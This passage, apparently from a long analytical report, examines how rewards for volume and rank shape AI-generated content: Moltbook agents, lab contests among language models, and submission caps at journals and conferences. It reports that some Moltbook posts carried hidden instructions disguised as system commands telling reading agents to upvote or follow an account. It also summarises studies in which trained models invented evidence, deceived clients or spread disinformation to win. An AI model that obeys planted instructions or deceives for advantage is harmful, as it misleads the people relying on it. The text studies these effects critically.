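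AI writing increased most at business schools that had shifted their publishing after the University of Texas at Dallas launched an influential list of journals in 2005. Gartenberg and colleagues treat that shift as a sign that a school rewards the number of papers in listed journals. If they are right, who uses AI to write more depends partly on the reward for volume, and not only on AI making writing easier.

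At Organization Science, the extra volume seldom helped authors, because editors and reviewers read the papers, which takes time that a ranking algorithm would not need. *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that the journal's editors reject almost all AI-written papers, most of them before review. Authors lose little, because they can send a rejected paper to another journal. Non-native English speakers, whom AI might have helped most, did not do better in review when they used it, and may have done worse.

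### Music and software

Li and Banks report that Spotify took down 75 million "spammy" AI-generated tracks, the largest known figure in music. AI clearly made this volume possible, but the removals don't show how much the tracks earned before Spotify deleted them. Because the tracks were so cheap to make, uploaders would not have needed to earn much to make a profit.

Reducing the work at one stage of production may do little to increase finished output. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At the upper figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra coding may have gone into better software, or testing and review may still take so long that a release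 requires nearly as much work as before, even when writing the code takes almost none.

Easier coding made more releases possible, but downloads did not keep pace, so the average release attracted fewer downloads. Developers may still have gained if the updates kept existing users from leaving, since download counts can miss those users.

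## What sets how often AI agents post: evidence from Moltbook

A novelist or shop owner who makes items with AI still decides how often to publish, but on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, AI agents do the posting and people are only meant to watch. The site closely resembles Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in thousands of topic forums. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) lists three public feeds: top, new and most discussed. Each agent has karma, a running score of the approval its posts and comments have received.

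Most agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the operator's own computer and wakes the agent at regular intervals. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an operator connects this "heartbeat" to Moltbook by installing an add-on, which tells the agent to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server each time it wakes and follow it. The file is a checklist that tells the agent to look at the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. Moltbook can therefore give new instructions to agents on thousands of computers by editing one file. Operators set their agent's personality and posting rules in separate files of their own.

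How often an agent posts could depend on these instructions or on social reward. If it depends on instructions, the rate should change when someone edits a file or a schedule, regardless of upvotes. If it depends on reward, an agent should post more after a post does well, as people on Reddit did in Srinivasan's data. If an agent only follows a checklist, a ranking system that rewards frequent posting won't get it to flood the feed unless someone tells it to.

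### From every four hours to every thirty minutes

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. They found archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, identified six changes to them, and compared activity on the site before and after each change.

On 5 February, Moltbook cut the interval between agents' checks from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that writes a post at one check in ten would go from 0.6 posts a day to 4.8 without changing its habits. In the following week, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that posts had multiplied faster than agents could comment on them, which would fit the Cournot model.

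But daily comments fell from a peak of 2.2 million between 4 and 6 February to below 10,000 by 11 and 12 February, when daily posts reached 148,897. Agents that checked the site eight times as often should have commented more, so the shorter interval can't be the whole explanation.

Moltbook also changed in two other ways that week. On 8 February, it limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The next day, agents published a flood of posts claiming digital tokens, which gave other agents little to discuss. If these token posts made up 64 percent of the week's total and none got a comment, the share of all posts with a comment would fall to 32 percent, even if 90 percent of ordinary posts still got one.

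The limits on new agents had little effect on how often they posted. Their average first-day posts fell from 3.78 to 3.57. That is still above the limit of three, so either some agents got around the limit or the study's first day doesn't match Moltbook's 24 hours. Comments fell much further, from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments could cause such a fall if a few agents had been writing nearly all of them. Otherwise, the newcomers must have been different from earlier ones, and many may have joined only to claim tokens.

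### A request to post less

Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts fell by 48 percent, from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to that line, the only change they studied that addressed an agent's reasons for posting.

The evidence is thin, however. It covers only four days after the change, and the date of the change is uncertain because the earliest archived copy of the new file is from 5 March. The fall may also simply have been the end of a surge in posting. In the week after 25 February, posts rose from 12,176 a day to 31,629, although Moltbook had not asked for more. It had relaxed its advice on following other agents and introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became visible, which if anything should have discouraged posting. Even after the 48 percent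 fall, agents were publishing 45 percent more posts a day than before the surge.

The rest of the new checklist had little visible effect. It made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. It also told agents to upvote everything they enjoyed, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. Agents that had not fetched the new file would explain this better than agents that followed the line about posting but ignored the top priority. Agents without the new file could not have been responding to its request to post less.

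Site totals also depend on both how many agents are active and how often each one posts. If half the agents had stopped and the rest had posted as before, daily posts would have fallen by about as much. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7 percent had stopped posting and commenting by the last two days of the study. Operators who lose interest and switch their agents off could therefore cause a fall that looks like obedience.

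An earlier change shows that before-and-after comparisons on Moltbook can mislead. On 14 February, the site told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion in its general forum, and such posts fell by 83 percent, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. These figures imply that all other posts, which the rule did not mention, fell by about 79 percent, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency promotion would probably have happened without the rule.

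Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour and soft guidance does not. The March result fits this conclusion poorly, because "do not post just because it's been a while" is guidance that an agent can ignore. Either the line halved posting, which would mean soft guidance can work very well, or it didn't, and the study has lost its best evidence that instructions control frequency.

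The schedule is a firmer reason to think that instructions matter, since an agent can't post unless it is woken. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, using a timer that woke each one about 400 times, or once every 25 minutes. They measured what the agents wrote, not how often they posted. Two agents with the same model but different personality files averaged 9 and 261 words per post or comment. The terser agent had been told to speak rarely but with confidence. Four agents with the same instructions but different models varied much less, from 96 to 216 words. An operator's instructions can evidently change the length of an agent's posts a great deal, and an instruction about frequency may well have a similar effect on how often it posts.

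### Do upvotes make agents post more?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, report that agents respond strongly to social reward. They followed 148,000 agents from 27 January to 28 February and found each one's most upvoted post. They then calculated

output ratio = posts after the most upvoted post / all the agent's posts

The ratio averaged about 60 percent among the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35 percent among those with 5 karma. Feng and colleagues treat a ratio above 50 percent as a sign that an agent became more active after its greatest success.

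The ratio doesn't measure speed, though. An agent that posts once a day for 20 days and has its best post on day five gets a ratio of 75 percent without ever changing its pace. Nor is 50 percent quite the right benchmark. If upvotes fall at random, so that each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the best, the expected ratio is

(n − 1) / (2n)

| Posts by the agent | Expected ratio if upvotes have no effect |
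|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 49.5% |

Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so their ratio should be lower even if no agent reacts to votes. This could account for most of the decline from 60 to 35 percent, leaving about ten points unexplained among the agents with the most karma.

Those ten points could come from changes on the site. As posts multiplied in February, each one got less attention, so an agent's most popular post was more likely to be an early one. Token posts would strengthen this bias. If an agent wrote ten ordinary posts and then claimed tokens a hundred times, its best post was probably among the first ten, which gives a ratio of at least 91 percent. The opposite bias is also possible, since agents that become well known may get more upvotes later. A better test would compare posting rates before and after a success with those of a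 control group, as Srinivasan did for people.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether upvotes change what agents write about. The researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of about ten and identified the best-scoring and worst-scoring 30 percent of each group. If agents learn from votes, their next group should be closer in meaning to the best-scoring posts and further from the worst-scoring ones. On average, the next group moved towards neither. The results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, a control that the output ratio lacks.

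The two studies don't contradict each other, because an agent could post more often without changing its subject. Feng and colleagues do report one change in content. After their best post, 71 percent of agents wrote posts that were less like their profile descriptions. But agents drifted away from their descriptions during their first week anyway, and token posts don't resemble any agent's description. An agent can also abandon its stated interests without moving towards what other agents like.

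Votes had few ways to influence agents in those weeks. Votes on Moltbook don't retrain the model behind an agent, whereas some experiments do train models to win an audience. An agent could learn from votes only by looking up how its posts had done. The checklist had no step for this until March, and more than 91 percent of authors never commented in their own threads. Over half of all posts had no upvotes. Agents may still have responded to votes in some cases, but the output ratio is poor evidence that they did.

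It is also unclear how much recognition an agent could gain by posting more. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues' *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between an agent's number of posts and its followers, so one accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Karma correlated more strongly with followers, at 0.43. Ting and colleagues infer that agents have learned to filter out noise, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from a weak positive correlation. Their sample is also small, with 3,050 posts and, judging by their network figures, only about 380 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues, with far more data, found almost no correlation between karma and either activity or followers, and the agent with the most karma had written four posts.

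### A token for every post

Some agents had a much more direct reason to post. Under a scheme called mbc-20, modelled on a way of creating tokens on Bitcoin, an agent could claim, or "mint", tokens by publishing a short line of code. A typical post claimed 100 units of a token called CLAW, whether or not anyone read or upvoted it, and the next post earned just as much. This was in effect a flat fee per item, where each extra post cost almost nothing to produce and no editor could reject it.

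Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 token posts on 9 February, 96 percent of everything published that day. Token posts made up 57 percent of the total over the whole period, which leaves only about 447,000 other posts for the month. Token posts could therefore easily have made up 64 percent of one week's posts, the share that would explain the fall in comments.

The size of the peak is uncertain because Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 148,897 posts in a day, two or three days later. At least one of the two collections must be missing posts or have wrong dates for some. The collections are more consistent on overall scale, with more than half a million token posts in each.

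In forums unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in which other agents discussed the flood. About a third were complaints, including one that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the token code). The complaints suggest that the flood crowded out other work. Nobody who claimed tokens had to care, because the reward did not depend on what readers thought.

The flood of posts is the clearest sign on Moltbook that a reward per post can raise volume. It is much weaker evidence that AI agents seek such rewards on their own initiative. An agent might have read about the scheme in its feed and joined in, but an operator could just as easily have told it to claim tokens, or written a simple script that posted the same line repeatedly without a language model.

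### The people behind the posts

One earlier flood almost certainly came from a person. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) traced 7,179 posts on 31 January to two accounts with similar names, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, and concluded that a single operator probably controlled both. Most of the posts offered "Karma for Karma", and 4,999 of them appeared within one minute, or about 83 a second, which is far too fast for an agent to be reading the feed and composing replies. Other posts contained hidden instructions, disguised as system commands, for any agent reading them to upvote or follow the account.

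This operator apparently wanted the rewards that Moltbook's rankings offer and sought them by posting in volume. In such a case, reward and instructions are compatible explanations, because the reward motivates the operator, whose software does the posting. The agent can therefore flood a ranking on the operator's behalf even if it is indifferent to karma.

Nobody knows how often people prompted agents to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate autonomous posting from human prompting by the regularity of an agent's timing. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. It treats a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous heartbeat and a result above 1.0 as a sign that a person was intervening. According to 10a Labs, one analysis using this approach estimated that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence.

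A high score suggests that something other than a plain heartbeat set the agent's pace, but it can't distinguish a person from a script. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts at a random half of those checks would score about 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them would score 0.95, although neither has any human help. Scripts that post in bursts can score above 1.0, also without human help. Among the 100 most active agents still running in March, Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 99 as irregular, with typical gaps of under four minutes between actions.

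Brach and colleagues also mention that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which they take to mean that operators often trigger posts themselves. But OpenClaw runs on the operator's computer, so an agent on a laptop may also stop posting at night because its owner has closed the lid.

Moltbook's checklist clearly did not set the pace of the most prolific accounts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the top account wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, about 426 a day. An agent that checks the site every 30 minutes and writes one post each time can publish only 48 a day. Brach and colleagues found that about 40 percent of accounts that posted exceeded a rate of ten posts an hour at some point in the site's first 12 days, although an account might reach that rate with two posts a few minutes apart.

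It is also unclear whether those accounts belonged to many people or a few. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at 106,916 X accounts that operators had linked to their agents. All but eight were linked to only one agent each, so the researchers conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms. But 71 percent of the X accounts had no profile picture or description, and the typical one had no followers. Accounts opened in bulk to register agents would look the same. Brach and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that a large fraction of the 1.5 million Moltbook accounts reported at the time may share one network origin.

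If a few people ran many agents, the three-post limit for newcomers would have given them a reason to open more accounts. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before the limit began to 68,629 in the week after. That rise could be a response to the limit, but it could also be ordinary growth while the site was famous.

### Moltbook since March 2026

On 10 March, one day after the 40-day study ended, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the site's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI division.

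Wilson and colleagues put the site's totals in May at 2 million posts and 15 million comments, from more than 200,000 agents with human-verified accounts. If that count is comparable with the 1.3 million posts collected by 9 March, agents had added roughly 10,000 posts a day since then, fewer than in the days just after the checklist's redesign. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analysed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found that attention to a post fades with time, much as it does on sites for people. An agent that wants to stay visible therefore has a reason to keep posting. These totals can't show whether agents post for that reason, or whether the request to post less had any lasting effect.

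## Experiments in which language models compete for rank

On Moltbook, the instructions, the schedule and the number of agents all changed within a few weeks, so nobody can tell how much the rankings alone affected what agents did. In a laboratory, researchers can change what wins while holding everything else fixed. Several teams have run contests in which a language model writes or edits an item and another program picks the winner. The models adapt to whatever wins, but whether their items get worse depends largely on the judge.

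### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. Each model turned product descriptions into sales pitches, politicians' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. It was instructed to stay truthful but could put anything in the message. It wrote two versions for each source. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, then chose the version they preferred and gave reasons.

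Training made the model more likely to write the kind of message the majority had chosen. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained original on 1,024 new sources per contest. They used GPT-4o to flag pitches that misrepresented the product, and statements or posts that contained disinformation. The table shows gains in percentage points above 50 percent, the share that two equal models would each win.

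| Contest and model | Flagged before training | Gain, trained on choices | Flagged after | Gain, trained on choices and reasons | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | +0.08 | 1.43% | +0.52 | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | +6.26 | 2.41% | +5.93 | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | +2.41 | 6.97% | +3.04 | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | +4.16 | 6.41% | +4.87 | 6.41% |
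| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | +5.44 | 3.97% | +7.51 | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | +2.82 | 6.64% | +2.43 | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract gives more striking pairs of numbers, but two of the three pairs combine results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Llama made that gain when trained on choices alone, and its deceptive pitches then rose by only 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise came from the other training method. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. Llama's rise was slightly larger, at 26.2 percent. The social media pair, a gain of 7.5 points and 188.6 percent more disinformation, comes from a single model.

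The percentage rises are large partly because flagged messages were rare to begin with. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57 percent, from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024, and its sales barely improved. Llama won more contests while its disinformation on social media fell by up to 29 percent.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often, by similar or larger margins on average, but the harms increased less consistently. They measured five kinds of harm, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, for two models and two training methods. Of these 20 measurements, 18 rose after training with the first audience and 13 with the second. Election disinformation did not rise on average with the second audience, but misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric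 rose in every case with both audiences.

### What the false claims contributed

Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, they can't explain most of the gain in sales. GPT-4o flagged claims in only 2.41 percent of the pitches Llama wrote after training on choices. Even if every one of those pitches won solely because of the claim, they would account for less than half of the 6.26-point gain, so the rest must have come from other changes in the writing. The same calculation can't rule out false statements as the main cause of the gain in elections, because the rate of flagged statements there was higher than the gain in percentage points.

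The gain in sales seems real. People shown pairs of product descriptions by El and Zou preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost exactly the share predicted using the simulated audience. But these people could not find out that a phone case described as silicone was made of something else, whereas actual customers could, and some would return it or leave a bad review.

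A test on larger models raises similar doubts. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and five other models bid for contracts, with GPT-4o as the client. Each model knew its true abilities and costs, and could rewrite its instructions once after a session. GPT-5's win rate then rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 percent. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents towards deception.

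However, GPT-5 had already deceived the client in 94 percent of sessions before any revision, so competition did not cause this behavior. Explicitly allowing deception in another version also raised GPT-5's share of deceptive turns to 78 percent, but the model won only 8 percent of contracts until it revised its instructions. GPT-5 therefore had win rates of 8 and 48 percent with the same share of deceptive turns, so something else in the revised bids probably caused most of the difference.

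Rewarding persuasion can still lead models to fabricate a great deal. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented claims much easier to identify than in a sales pitch. It had three turns to persuade a simulated juror and was rewarded almost entirely for raising the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10 percent, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps.

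These prosecutors had no rival, so a reward that depends on persuasion and ignores truth is enough to cause the effect, even without competition. Misrepresentation and invented evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with a persuaded juror, but so were honest tactics such as logical argument. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. With all three, the small Qwen models were about as persuasive as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 at a given level of honesty. Teaching a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

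It is unclear how much newer models would deceive in a contest, since tests of deception outside contests give conflicting results. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which puts agents under pressure to finish tasks, GPT-6 Astra rarely deceived and Claude Opus 5 showed no clear case of deception, while Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived most often. In *DecepEval* (2026), every kind of inducement increased deception in all nine models, including Claude Opus 5, and incentives increased it most in eight of them. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave when a sale or a place in a ranking depends on its answer.

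### Learning what a hidden ranker prefers

Unlike the contests above, which reward persuasion, search engines mostly reward relevance. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) used a ranker that rewards relevance and reported a different result. Five agents start with the same short document and compete to rank first for a search query. In each of 30 rounds, every agent sees the previous rankings, but not the scores or how the ranker works, and may rewrite its document in up to about 150 words. In the main experiments, the ranker was E5, a model that compares the meaning of a document with that of the query.

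Mordo and colleagues trained some agents before the contests on pairs of documents, one that had ranked first and one that had ranked last, to make them more likely to write documents like the top-ranked ones. The best of these agents, a small Mistral model, competed against four untrained agents built on different models. It ranked first in 60 percent of rounds, compared with 11 percent for its best rival and the 20 percent expected if all five were equal. Trained versions of Gemma and Qwen also beat their untrained rivals, each winning about a third of rounds. The trained version of Llama only tied, at 24 percent.

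The trained Mistral won 75 percent of rounds against four untrained copies of itself, and the best copy won 10 percent. That gap exaggerates the trained model's advantage, because the copies split the remaining wins. In one-on-one rounds, the trained model won 72 to 74 percent.

Mistral won 60 percent of rounds when its training examples came from repeated contests between agents, but only 29 percent when they came from isolated rewrites of one document. Mordo and colleagues infer that an agent has to learn how rivals respond as well as what the ranker rewards. The skill also carried over to other rankers, though unevenly. Agents trained on E5 won 27 to 29 percent of rounds under three rankers they had not trained on, and agents trained on another ranker, Contriever, won 44 to 58 percent. A producer could therefore practise on a public ranker and still gain on a secret one.

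Mordo and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of sentences that the original document supported, and the trained Mistral scored higher than the untrained one in most rounds. Its first-round documents were also more relevant to the query. In a separate test based on an earlier contest between students, the trained Mistral scored 0.41 for faithfulness and the untrained one 0.35, well below the students' 0.79. A larger untrained model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.94 and climbed slightly further in the rankings than the trained Mistral. The unfaithful rewriting seems to have come more from the weakness of small models than from the pursuit of rank.

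These results are compatible with El and Zou's because the judges rewarded different things. When a ranker compares a document with a query, an agent can rise in the ranking by staying on topic. A simulated shopper who can't check claims may respond to an invented detail as readily as to a true one.

An agent's advantage also depends on how many others have learned the same strategies. Only one document can rank first, so five equally well-trained agents would again win 20 percent each on average. When Mordo and colleagues added more trained agents to a contest, the documents became more alike but ranked no better overall. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which looks for rewriting strategies that still work when rivals rewrite too, cites a similar finding that pages competing to appear in AI answers gain less from a strategy when several of them use it.

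### Rewriting pages to resemble the winners

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, asked what happens to a whole collection of pages when many producers copy whatever ranks well. They used web pages, news, debate texts and descriptions of books, video games and retail products, with 20 queries in each of these six domains and five to ten documents per query. Each of the 20 rounds had the same steps:

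1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. A statistical model compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, subheadings and number of quotations, and picked the five that best separated them. The winners' average on these five became the target.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29 percent of the other documents to move them towards the target, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.

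Every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues then calculated how strongly these ratings correlated with closeness to the winning profile.

| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
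| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Quality rose in retail, barely changed in news and debate, and declined in the other three, with the largest decline in books.

A signal can lose its meaning in this way without any page getting worse. Suppose that five of ten pages are good, and that four good pages and one weak page have subheadings. A reader who picks a page with subheadings then gets a good one 80 percent of the time. If producers add subheadings to three more weak pages without improving them, the figure drops to 50 percent, and those producers have gamed the signal. If they had instead changed something unrelated at random, such as sentence length, subheadings would have stayed as informative as before.

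Gao and colleagues tested whether copying winners has an effect beyond that of rewriting by giving the rewriter random targets in three domains. With random targets, the correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news. When the rewriter copied winners, it fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 respectively. Copying winners therefore seems to lower the correlation more than rewriting alone does. The debate comparison is weak, though, because the correlation with random targets started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall.

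The decline across the six domains was also small and not always steady. The average correlation between quality and closeness to the winning profile started at 0.12, so closeness accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in quality before any rewriting. In news, the correlation fell to 0.074 by round 10, rose above its starting value to 0.191 at round 15, and dropped to 0.060 by round 20. The measure covers only five surface features, while the ranker reads the whole text, so the ranker could still have been placing good documents near the top for other reasons.

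An audit by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found invented content in only 3.4 percent of 3,472 rewrites. The experiment can't show whether agents would choose to chase a ranking, because the researchers identified the winning features and told the rewriter to copy them.

### Competitors with one item each

In all three experiments, each competitor has one item per contest. El and Zou's model submits one message, Mordo and colleagues' agents maintain one document, and the number of pages in Gao and colleagues' experiment is fixed. Competitors cannot improve their chances by entering more items, so the flood of cheap items that the Cournot model predicts could not have happened, however strongly the models responded to rewards. The contests also leave out anything that would limit a flood, such as a cost per item, followers who tire of seeing too many items, or a reputation to lose.

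The contests also don't reward newness. Mordo and colleagues' agents changed their documents less as the rounds went on, since an agent in first place risks its position by rewriting. On a site that ranks older documents lower, an unchanged document would fall, and the same agents might have learned to keep revising.

Of the 25 features in *CHASE*, the closest to a recency signal is the number of years mentioned in the text. When this feature was a target, the rewriter was told to include more recent years "to signal freshness". That would be close to a token update, and language models do tend to rank pages with newer dates higher. Year mentions were among the three most predictive features in the web and debate domains at the start, but in no domain at rounds 10 or 20. Gao and colleagues do not report separately how adding years affected a page's rank, and no agent could change a publication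 date.

Simulated social networks have feeds, but researchers usually fix how often agents publish. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), a random draw decides whether an agent posts, and the language model only writes the text. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) gives every agent the same probability of each action, and *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) sets the likelihood of posting and the number of actions per round. The feed in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) favours recent posts, but the experiment is about how agents react to posts, not how often they write them. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), a language model uses current trends and each creator's recent results to plan three days of posts, choosing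 themes, captions and hashtags. The standard plan it replaces has exactly one entry a day.

Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, come closest to letting agents choose how much to publish. Thirty agents running on GPT-4o mini discussed climate change for 15 rounds. After an opening round in which everyone had to post, each agent divided three actions a round among posting, commenting, sending a private message and doing nothing. One of the five rewards in the study, for self-presentation, pays for posting directly:

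reward = (1 − β) × (posts / actions) + β × feedback

Feedback depends on average likes minus dislikes per post and runs from about 0.12, if everyone dislikes the posts, to 0.88, if everyone likes them. β sets how much feedback counts. If β is one half, an agent that writes three posts that get no reactions earns 0.75, while one that writes a single post that everyone likes and then does nothing earns 0.61. This strongly rewards frequency, so an agent that understood it would fill every round with posts.

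Schneider and colleagues report that rewards generally rose over the rounds and that agents could partly control the self-presentation reward by posting. They do not report how many posts the agents wrote, so the rise could have come from more posts or better-liked ones. Even if the agents did post more, that would show only that they can follow a stated goal, because they knew their rewards and in some runs a coach told them which to improve. They could not have discovered what a ranking favours, because there was no ranking and every agent saw all the public posts from the previous round.

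## Caps, fees and other rules that weaken the reward for volume

The laboratory contests allowed each competitor only one item, so nobody could win by entering more. Few open rankings are that strict, but milder rules can also reduce the reward for volume. We can compare these rules using the Cournot model, with ten equal producers who share traffic worth 1,000 and pay 0.1 for each item. With no rule, each publishes 900 items and earns a profit of 10.

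### A cap or a fee

If the platform lets each producer publish at most nine items, all ten publish nine, because each item still brings in far more than it costs. Each producer gets traffic worth 100, as before, but spends only 0.9 on items, for a profit of about 99. The producers would all like to agree to such a limit but can't trust one another to keep it, so they benefit when the platform enforces it.

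A fee of 9.9 per item also cuts output to nine each, because it raises the total cost of an item to 10. But each producer pays 89.1 in fees, which leaves a profit of 10, the same as with no rule. The platform collects the 891 that producers used to spend on taking traffic from one another. If it shared the fees equally among the ten producers, each would earn a profit of about 99, as under the cap. Output would rise slightly, to about ten items each, because each producer would get back a tenth of their own fees.

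Extra accounts can defeat a cap. A producer who secretly opens a second account publishes 18 of the 99 items, and their profit rises from 99 to 180. With 91 accounts, that producer could publish 819 items, take 91 percent of the traffic and make a profit of 828. If accounts are free and all ten producers open 100 each, they are back to publishing 900 items each. Extra accounts don't help a producer avoid a fee per item, since 90 items cost the same in fees whether they come from one account or ten.

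A cap therefore works only if opening another account costs the producer more than the account adds to profit. In the example, the second account adds about 81, so an identity check or a charge per account would have to cost the producer more than that.

### Limits that few people reach

In September 2023, Amazon lowered its limit on new Kindle titles to three a day per account. Amazon told Publishers Weekly that it had not seen a spike in publishing but wanted to protect against abuse. It expected the change to affect very few publishers and offered exceptions. Amazon confirmed the new limit to the Authors Guild, which noted that Kindle had limits before.

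A limit of three books a day allows 1,095 a year. Coral Hart reportedly released 200 romance novels in a year, and the limit would have allowed that many in about ten weeks. About 3,300 accounts publishing three books a day could have supplied all of the roughly 300,000 e-books released on Kindle each month in late 2025. The limit can stop someone from uploading hundreds of books in an afternoon, but it doesn't reduce the reward for publishing a book a week or even a book a day.

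Research has stricter caps. arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October.

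That was 4.4 percent more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8 percent a month. The first month therefore gives no sign of a slowdown, though submissions might have grown even faster without the limit. As the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can easily get round it by taking turns. Five co-authors could post ten joint papers a month without opening extra accounts.

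STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition, with exceptions on request. The two previous editions had each drawn about 800 papers. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new policies, and its public list showed 1,665.

Submissions roughly doubled despite the cap, growing faster than at two related conferences, SODA (50 percent) and ITCS (66 percent). The cap may still have kept some papers out, but it only blocks an author's sixth and later papers. Submissions can still multiply if new authors arrive or if people who used to send one paper send three.

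A high cap affects few authors. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limited each author to 20 papers, a number it says fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded the year before. ICLR also lets each author submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In 2026, about 20 percent of submissions had no qualified reviewer, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had submitted more than one such paper. The limit would have affected about 8 percent of all submissions, and removed about half of those if each of these people had submitted two. According to STOC's committee, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as for 2026.

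### How to count a joint paper

Most caps on submissions per author count a joint paper in full against everyone who wrote it. With a limit of five papers each, ten people can submit 50 papers if they work alone but only five if they write everything together. Splitting each paper's count equally among its authors would remove that difference, but it would also let one author submit 50 papers by adding nine idle colleagues to every paper.

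Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes a compromise. Each of a paper's k authors is charged

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

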